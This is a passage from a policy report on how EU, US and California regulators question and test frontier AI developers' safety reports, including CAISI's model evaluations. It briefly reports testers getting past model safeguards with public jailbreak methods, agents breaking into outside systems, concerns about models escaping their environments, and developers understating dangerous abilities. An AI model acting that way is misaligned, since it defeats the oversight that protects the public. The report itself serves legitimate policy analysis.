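Evaluations depend heavily on the kind of access, which a separate regulation covers. According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, the regulation requires the Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. It also sets rules for choosing independent experts and, where a fine is possible, for the company's right to see the file and comment on preliminary findings. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

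The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum is the limit for developers with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Under Article 101, the 3% limit also applies to general-purpose model providers that intentionally or negligently ignore an information request, give false information or refuse access to a model. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or refusing access, but that is the Act's limit for giving false information to national authorities.

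At about the same time, the Office opened channels for people who might contradict a developer's account. Staff and others who work with a provider can report violations securely, and companies that build products on a general-purpose model can report its provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An engineer who knows that a company left a bad test result out of its Model Report can therefore tell the Office, which would be unlikely to learn of the omission from the report.

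### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, and Virkkunen made them public two days later in the interview with Euractiv. They followed a series of security incidents at leading AI companies. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The safety questions covered four subjects:

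- how the companies protect their models, through cybersecurity and physical security, from theft by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

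A signatory should already have told the Office much of this in its Model Report. The Commission has not said why the Office asked anyway. Some reports may have been missing or vague, some recipients may never have signed the Code, or the Office may have wanted answers that would expose a company to a fine if they were false. As Virkkunen described them, the questions are more about how companies work than how dangerous their models are. The answers could show that a company has a procedure for monitoring misuse, but finding out how much misuse it catches would take further work.

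The Commission also asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, but according to Euractiv, many had published only a sketchy one or none. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary or had not replied to its informal questions on copyright.

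Accounts of who received which questions differ slightly. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports a spokesman's statement that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training, without separating the subjects. Mätzler describes requests to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Euractiv treats the safety and copyright requests as separate. If either of the last two accounts is right, the total of more than 30 doesn't show how many companies had to answer safety questions. That number is not public and may be small.

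Some leading developers received no safety request. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some providers over the previous months. The Office may have had satisfactory answers from them, making a formal request unnecessary. But informal dialogue need not leave a dated document with specific questions and a deadline, as a formal request does, so there is even less evidence of a review for these companies than for the ones the Office questioned.

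### What a "simple request" means

According to Mätzler, the Office titled the documents "Simple request for information", though Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. The term comes from other EU law. In competition cases and under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can ask for information either by simple request or by formal decision. It can fine a company for a false or misleading answer in both cases, but it can fine a company for not replying only if it asked by decision.

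Article 91 of the AI Act makes no such distinction. A provider that receives a request must supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. But the Commission seems to intend something like the older two-stage practice. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send another, after which the company risks a fine for failing to reply. So a developer that doesn't respond probably gets a second chance, but one that gives false information may not.

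### What had followed by December 2026

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in the autumn about agents that had broken into outside systems, after it judged that the documents the companies had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. There is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92, a finding of breach or a fine. The European Commission's official summary of the AI Board's meeting on 18 November lists discussions of AI capabilities and incidents but none of these three steps. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not mention them either in its account of the 16 November meeting at which the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work. Mätzler, writing on 2 December, was still drawing lessons from the August requests.

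Three or four months is a short time for a regulator to finish a case, so the lack of fines by itself means little. The lack of a known evaluation is more telling, because the Office doesn't have to find a breach before it tests a model. The Office could still have begun an evaluation without announcing it.

### Should the Office talk first?

There is a decent case for informal contact. The rules are new, and the Code lets each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company can misjudge what the Office expects without hiding anything. A call might clear that up in an afternoon. A formal request takes longer to prepare, and a company that could be fined for an incomplete answer will want its lawyers to check every sentence, so its engineers may well say more in a meeting.

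Dialogue can also begin before the Office can demand much. Its talks about Mythos started when the model was not available in the EU and the Commission had no enforcement powers. A willing company can also provide access sooner than a formal procedure would. The Next Web reported that ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. The Commission probably could not have consulted the AI Board, specified the technical conditions and obtained access in that time.

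If a provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk during a structured dialogue under Article 93, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, as Christoph explains. Christoph would like the Office to use this procedure early. It is a formal procedure, and there is no evidence that any technical compliance dialogue has led to one.

Much of the criticism concerns cases where companies were less willing to cooperate. Some developers ignored the informal copyright questions until the Commission could compel an answer. ENISA got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic announced the model and more than three months after the company agreed to access in principle. The US export order may explain part of that delay, but in the meantime the EU had to rely on other people's accounts of a model that its own officials considered a serious concern.

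Christoph recommended in May that the Office ask every signatory to show how it was meeting its commitments, so that gaps would be found before they became accepted practice. The precedent was the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of those early cases produced a fine in the first year, but in Christoph's view they led platforms to take the law more seriously. In August, the Office instead left out developers with which it was already in close dialogue. That rewards companies for talking to the Office, which may be the intention, but companies then answer different questions under different conditions, and the Office loses a chance to compare their answers.

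By October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk reports that in November three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The groups asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The call for verification is more important for the Office's treatment of submissions, because a formal request can produce a more careful declaration but still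 leaves the Office relying on the developer's own account.

The Office could address some of these objections without giving up dialogue. After each round of talks, it could send a short request under Article 91 asking the company to confirm in writing what it told officials. This would take little effort and give the next official a record to work from. It would also expose the company to a penalty for false answers, which doesn't seem to apply to statements made in informal meetings. Nothing on record suggests that the Office has done this with the companies it left out in August.

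## What happened to the reports filed with the US government in 2024?

The US government required leading AI developers to report on their models about a year and a half before the EU's duties began. The government issued one survey and drafted a rule for regular reporting before President Donald Trump revoked the order behind these efforts in January 2025. Companies answered the survey, but there is no public record of anyone testing their answers, and no assessment of them has been published.

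### What developers had to report

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Under Section 4.2, the Commerce Secretary had to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. As under the EU's rules, safeguards didn't exempt a model that met this definition.

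The Federal Register (2024), in which BIS later set out its proposed rule, lists what the companies had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response;
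- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

The government asked for test results, including on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software vulnerabilities, or could copy itself. It asked only for results from tests a company had conducted, so companies that did little testing had less to report. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

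### A defence law for AI safety

Biden did this without new legislation by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the national defence. Section 705 lets the government demand information and reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It expressly covers studies of what American industry can do for defence, and BIS had long used it to survey manufacturers.

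BIS therefore had to justify AI safety reports on defence supply grounds. It argued that military equipment and cybersecurity products would increasingly contain these models, so the government needed to know who was building them, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. It also wanted to prepare industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. BIS expected the reports to help officials decide what to buy, fund or protect. Section 4.2 required developers to report but did not authorise the government to delay a release.

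Republicans objected to the legal basis from the start. At a hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent and concerning, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the Act was meant for supplying munitions in wartime. Raimondo replied that modern defence also depended on AI, chips, data centres and drones. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), which recounts the exchange, adds that the Act exists to remedy shortages and that there was no shortage of AI.

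The shortage argument is weak against section 705, which plainly allows the government to collect information for industry studies. The critics had a better case against permanent reporting. Although a single survey of AI companies looks like an industry study, requiring them to report safety tests every three months indefinitely seems much closer to regulation.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Raimondo said companies would have 30 days to respond and that refusing would be "a red flag for me", according to a Reuters story reposted by the blog plawiuk (2024). Answers would therefore have been due in late February.

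The White House's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to the Associated Press' *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* (2024). A survey was a poor way to find that out because the companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but didn't have to follow a common standard, so good results from two companies could have meant quite different things.

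Nine months later, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirmed that developers had reported red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters. It didn't name the companies or say how many had answered. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. The red-team results therefore probably concerned models that were below that threshold or not yet in use.

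The answers probably went to BIS's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, which the proposed rule lists as its contact, though no public document confirms this. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of that part of BIS, testified to the Senate in July 2024. According to the printed record of that hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), she called the bureau's surveys "highly confidential and bespoke" and said they inform export controls and the bureau's work with other agencies. She was describing BIS surveys in general, and her prepared statement gave no results from the AI survey.

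In the same year that it collected red-team results from AI companies, BIS asked Congress for money to hire specialists in critical technologies, because its budget had stayed at $191 million for two years. Kendler also told the senators that BIS was seeking authority to bring in technical experts temporarily.

### How BIS planned to question developers

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed replacing the one-off January exercise with regular reporting. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the January exercise as a "pilot survey". The draft rule is still the clearest federal plan for questioning developers about what they submit.

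A company would have to notify BIS by email if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would apply to acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold would have about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier compute example and, at 40% use, could complete a reportable training run in 29 days.

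Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and a developer planned to start a large training run that September. This example uses invented dates for BIS's actions because the draft gave the bureau no deadlines.

| Stage | Time allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company notifies BIS of the planned run | Fixed dates every quarter | 15 April |
| BIS sends its questions | No limit | 1 May |
| Company answers | 30 days | 31 May |
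| BIS points out that an answer is incomplete | No limit | 10 June |
| Company resubmits | 14 days, repeated until complete | 24 June |
| BIS asks for clarification | No limit | 1 July |
| Company replies | 7 days, unless BIS grants an extension | 8 July |
| Company files its next notification, and BIS sends new questions | Next quarterly date | 15 July |

BIS could have finished a full round of questions before training began. It could have asked about plans and security, but there would have been no model to test yet, so red-team results would have come up in a later quarter. A company with no more reportable activities would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting to BIS.

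Under the draft, every notification would automatically lead to written questions, whereas the EU's AI Office can receive a Model Report and ask nothing. The draft also included a completeness check with a short deadline for corrections. But the procedure ended with the company's last reply. The draft didn't provide for testing a model, recording a conclusion or publishing anything, although the Defense Production Act would have let officials inspect premises and question staff under oath.

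Companies also couldn't tell how demanding the questionnaires would be, as the law firm Dorsey's *AI Models and Computing Clusters Reporting* (2024) pointed out. The draft listed the same four subjects as the executive order and let BIS add others. BIS expected companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the questionnaires. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, or roughly two weeks' work for one person. A company could describe its safety tests in that time, but could hardly prepare evidence that would let an outsider check them.

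### What the public comments asked for

About 50 comments arrived by the 11 October 2024 deadline, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. Industry mostly wanted a lighter reporting burden. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions. It also wanted companies with nothing new to report to be allowed to simply confirm that, which the draft already permitted.

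BIS had chosen quarterly reports because it wanted timely information on a predictable schedule. Its case was fairly strong, because under annual reporting a company that decided on a new training run shortly after filing could finish it, and perhaps release the model, before the next report was due. But CCIA's objection about the follow-up questions was reasonable, since seven days is very little time to explain a complicated test to someone who hasn't seen it.

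Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds to decide who must report.

Other comments asked BIS to demand more. *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, recommended fuller reporting of red-team results, a register of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for company workers. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* suggested interviewing employees about their safety concerns and their models' abilities. It also recommended that companies forecast dangerous capabilities and supply a summary that non-experts could read.

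Several of these proposals would have given BIS evidence beyond the company's official answers. An engineer might admit in an interview that a test was rushed, and BIS could learn from a chip register that a company had more computing power than it reported. BIS could have used both even with few experts, because neither would have required it to test a model itself.

### What the revocation changed

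Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect the reports. BIS hadn't finalised its rule, so no regulation required companies to send them either. Searches found neither a final rule nor a formal notice withdrawing the proposed one. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still lists it as a proposal. Agencies normally respond to comments when they issue a final rule, so the commenters never got an answer.

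The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so BIS could in principle have sent another survey. Kendler had told the Senate that the survey power would expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. Early in 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Kessler, Trump's nominee to lead BIS, whether the bureau would use section 705 of the Act to look for weaknesses in supply chains. In *Kessler to Warren QFRs Response*, he promised only to consider whether this would be appropriate. The exchange didn't cover AI developers' reports.

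The answers from 2024 remained confidential after the order ended because the Act forbids the government to publish survey information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. There is no public statement on whether BIS kept the answers, shared them with the government's model testers or destroyed them.

In October 2024, the Commerce Department published one sentence about the companies' answers, saying only that it had received them. The proposed rule, the statements from BIS and the Commerce Department, and Kendler's prepared testimony contain no assessment of the reports, and they don't mention any follow-up question, check on a company's claim or change that a company made as a result. BIS may have done some of this in private. It could perhaps have published combined figures, such as how many companies had tested their models for help with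 biological weapons, without exposing any one company's secrets.

### No compulsory replacement by December 2026

No compulsory federal reporting scheme for frontier developers had replaced this one by early December 2026. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warned that this could leave gaps if major developers declined. An earlier draft had more compulsory elements and allowed up to 90 days, but the White House dropped it in May after technology executives lobbied against it, according to CPO Magazine. Members of Congress had proposed compulsory testing, but none of their bills had become law.

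The export-control order that Anthropic received in June 2026 was compulsory, but it limited access to the company's models and didn't require the company to report on them. The Miami Herald noted doubts about whether export law covers models that customers use remotely. In his *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Rep. Liccardo asked the department to explain the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind its decision and to say who had prepared them. Under the rule BIS proposed in 2024, the department would probably already have had Anthropic's own red-team results, along with the right to have its questions about them answered within 30 days.

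## Do US federal model tests check what developers report?

Unlike the compulsory federal survey of 2024, CAISI's work includes testing models that developers lend to it. But CAISI chooses its own tests, and there is no public record of it checking a safety report submitted by an American developer. The closest public example is a comparison of CAISI's results with a technical report published by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

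### Access by agreement

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

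*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could presumably stop supplying models without penalty. NIST announced that the agreements covered access to models, joint research and feedback, but it didn't mention any safety report for the institute to check. The Congressional Research Service later pointed out that the agreements also didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

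Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and changed its job. It was to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to compare American AI with that of adversaries and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. These duties are awkward for a reviewer because CAISI examines American companies' models while defending those companies' interests abroad, and it needs their goodwill to get the models. A company that disliked a result could in principle stop cooperating, though that doesn't show that CAISI's tests are lenient.

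Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit its new mandate, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with reduced or missing safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which may be necessary for questions about nuclear weapons.

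By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It has published only a handful. The agreements are meant to encourage voluntary product improvements, so CAISI can tell a company about a serious problem but can't make it fix the problem or delay a release.

### The joint tests of late 2024

Two early tests give the best public view of how pre-release testing worked. The American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They published joint reports, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, each within a month of the model's release.

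The institutes tested Sonnet's and o1's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They compared Sonnet with its previous version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Sonnet.

On a public set of 40 hacking challenges, the American testers found that Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). A gap of one challenge means very little. OpenAI's o1 solved 18 (45%), including three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models had solved.

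The institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards, and the American team bypassed them in most cases using publicly known methods. Earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

Both teams shared their findings with the developer before release, but neither report identifies anything the developer changed as a result. The institutes also warned that their time and resources were limited, and that longer testing might have led to other conclusions. They compared models with each other, so the results don't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's own account of its model was accurate.

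In a later case, testing did lead to a documented correction, though after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) reports that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later tested the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown security weaknesses that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

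This is a good argument for independent testing, because even a careful reading of the developer's report would not have revealed weaknesses the developer hadn't noticed. The testing also worked without any legal power. But a company has a strong reason to fix a security hole in its own product quickly. It might respond differently to a finding that its new model was too dangerous to release, and no public case shows how a company responds to such a finding.

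### Turning to Chinese models

Since it was renamed, CAISI has focused its published evaluations on Chinese models. Most of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test them.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to MeriTalk, but CAISI called the results preliminary and stressed that it wasn't endorsing any system or developer.

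Lutnick's department promotes American AI, so it had a clear interest in that result. Outsiders should therefore examine how CAISI chose its tests and comparison models more closely than they would for a tester with no stake in the outcome.

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It ran eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering hacking, software engineering, scientific and general knowledge, and mathematics. It also scored how closely the answers of Kimi and other models, including GPT-5, followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. These last scores have little to do with the dangers that developers' risk reports cover, though they may well interest a government buyer.

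### DeepSeek V4 and its maker's claims

CAISI came much closer to reviewing a developer's report when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In its technical report, DeepSeek presented the model as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI first checked whether it had set the model up correctly. It ran the model on chips it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. CAISI then ran the rest of its own test suite, which it had fixed beforehand so that it couldn't pick benchmarks by their results.

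| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
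| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |

DeepSeek's claim that its model roughly equals Opus 4.6 looks reasonable from the first three rows but much worse from the last three, which don't appear in DeepSeek's report. Two of those, PortBench and the abstract puzzles, use tasks that aren't public, so a developer can't easily train on them, deliberately or by accident. That may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek may also have chosen the benchmarks on which its model did well. In either case, DeepSeek could have reported every number correctly and still drawn too generous a conclusion.

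To turn these scores into a lag in months, CAISI borrowed a method from the design of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ, each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, from all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converted the abilities into scores, on a scale where every 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3^2.3), so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI also looked up when American models had reached DeepSeek's level.

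The eight-month figure depends on which tests are averaged. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subjects, and a suite with more mathematics and less hacking would have made DeepSeek look better. The evaluation also had smaller problems. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the 285 challenges, and CAISI's SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' because its setup differs. It also hadn't yet published a full description of PortBench, one of the tests that counted most against DeepSeek, so outsiders couldn't repeat it.

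Still, this is the only published federal evaluation that compares a developer's claims with the government's results and explains the difference. DeepSeek's report was a public document, and there is no sign that the company submitted it to CAISI or that CAISI sent the company questions. CAISI could apply the same approach to an American developer's risk report, but it would have to look for understated abilities rather than the overstated ones common in advertising, because a company arguing that a model is safe to release is tempted to understate its dangerous abilities. CAISI would then have to try harder than the developer did to bring out those abilities.

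### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in 2026. The model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. They appeared better than those of other Chinese open-weight models at resisting attempts to trick or hijack the model. CAISI cautioned that people who run any open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards, however robust.

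In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model was already available through Moonshot, and the company planned to release the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their first results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). That left Moonshot a few days to reconsider releasing the weights. The institutes report no response from the company.

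In one test, the models had to develop working attacks from known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average.

The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, while the two strongest models tested earlier completed it six and seven times. With only 10 attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models were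 not penalized for setting off alarms.

For the comparison, the institutes switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The results are therefore a fair comparison of ability, but they don't show which model would be more useful to a criminal in practice.

| Model tested | Compared with | Developer's own claims | Known change before release |
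|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (2024) | Earlier Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-preview | No comparison published | None |
| o1 (2024) | GPT-4o, o1-preview, both Sonnets | No comparison published | None |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | No comparison models reported | No comparison published | None. OpenAI fixed two flaws after release |
| Three DeepSeek models (2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | No submitted report known | Models already public |
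| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 and others | No submitted report known | Model already public |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | CAISI compared its results with DeepSeek's public report | Model already public |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | American and other Chinese models | No submitted report known | Model already public |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | GLM-5.2 and leading American models | No submitted report known | None before the planned release of the weights |

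CAISI chose the tests in every case. This makes sense because a company that picks the tests can avoid its model's weak points. But CAISI's tests may not cover the claims that matter most in a company's report. If Anthropic reported that its model couldn't help with a particular step in making a pathogen, a good general biology score from CAISI wouldn't show whether that was true.

### The classified framework

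Some federal testing has become less public. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and help choose the trusted partners that get early access to it. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to require a licence or approval before release.

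CAISI's part in this is unclear. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency design the process, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" but don't have to.

The Congressional Research Service expected that companies taking part might face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. That would be the closest the federal government has come to examining developers' own safety evidence since the 2024 survey. Whether any official has asked such questions is unknown, because the government hasn't released the details. In August, after companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta reviewed a draft of the framework in Washington, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The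 White House finalised the framework that month but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A lawsuit by Protect Democracy then produced 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of benchmarks it can't see. The government has a decent reason to keep the test questions secret, since publishing them would let developers train on them and might help attackers. The case seems weaker for withholding which kinds of ability it tests, how many models it has examined and how often it disagreed with a developer.

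The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a different weakness. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no independent expert is in a position to catch mistakes. The federation suggested using research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Their assessment would take time from an already short 30-day window, but that seems worthwhile for a decision that the public can't check.

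The government intervened in releases during 2026. Besides the export controls on Anthropic, the White House told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). None of CAISI's published evaluations explains either decision. A federal test may have prompted one or both, but there is no public evidence that one did.

### The October 2026 task force

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump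 and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The leaders also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

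Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief, is to build a reporting system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

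An early-warning channel could be useful, particularly if officials pass warnings on to other companies with the same weakness, but running one is different from reviewing risk reports. No published plan assigns the task force to question developers about their safety tests or compare their reports with CAISI's results. The task force could still take on that role, since "model control and accountability" is broad enough to include it.

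### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would make federal review compulsory. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could presumably compare a report with the work behind it, though most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

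## What does California do with the reports it receives?

SB 53 has required frontier developers to report to California since January 2026, but it obliges Cal OES to review only their reports of critical safety incidents. No public record shows how many reports Cal OES has received or whether it has questioned a developer about one. The state has sued one frontier developer over its safety practices, but press accounts of the case mention older laws, not SB 53.

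### Four documents and one duty to review

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires four kinds of document.

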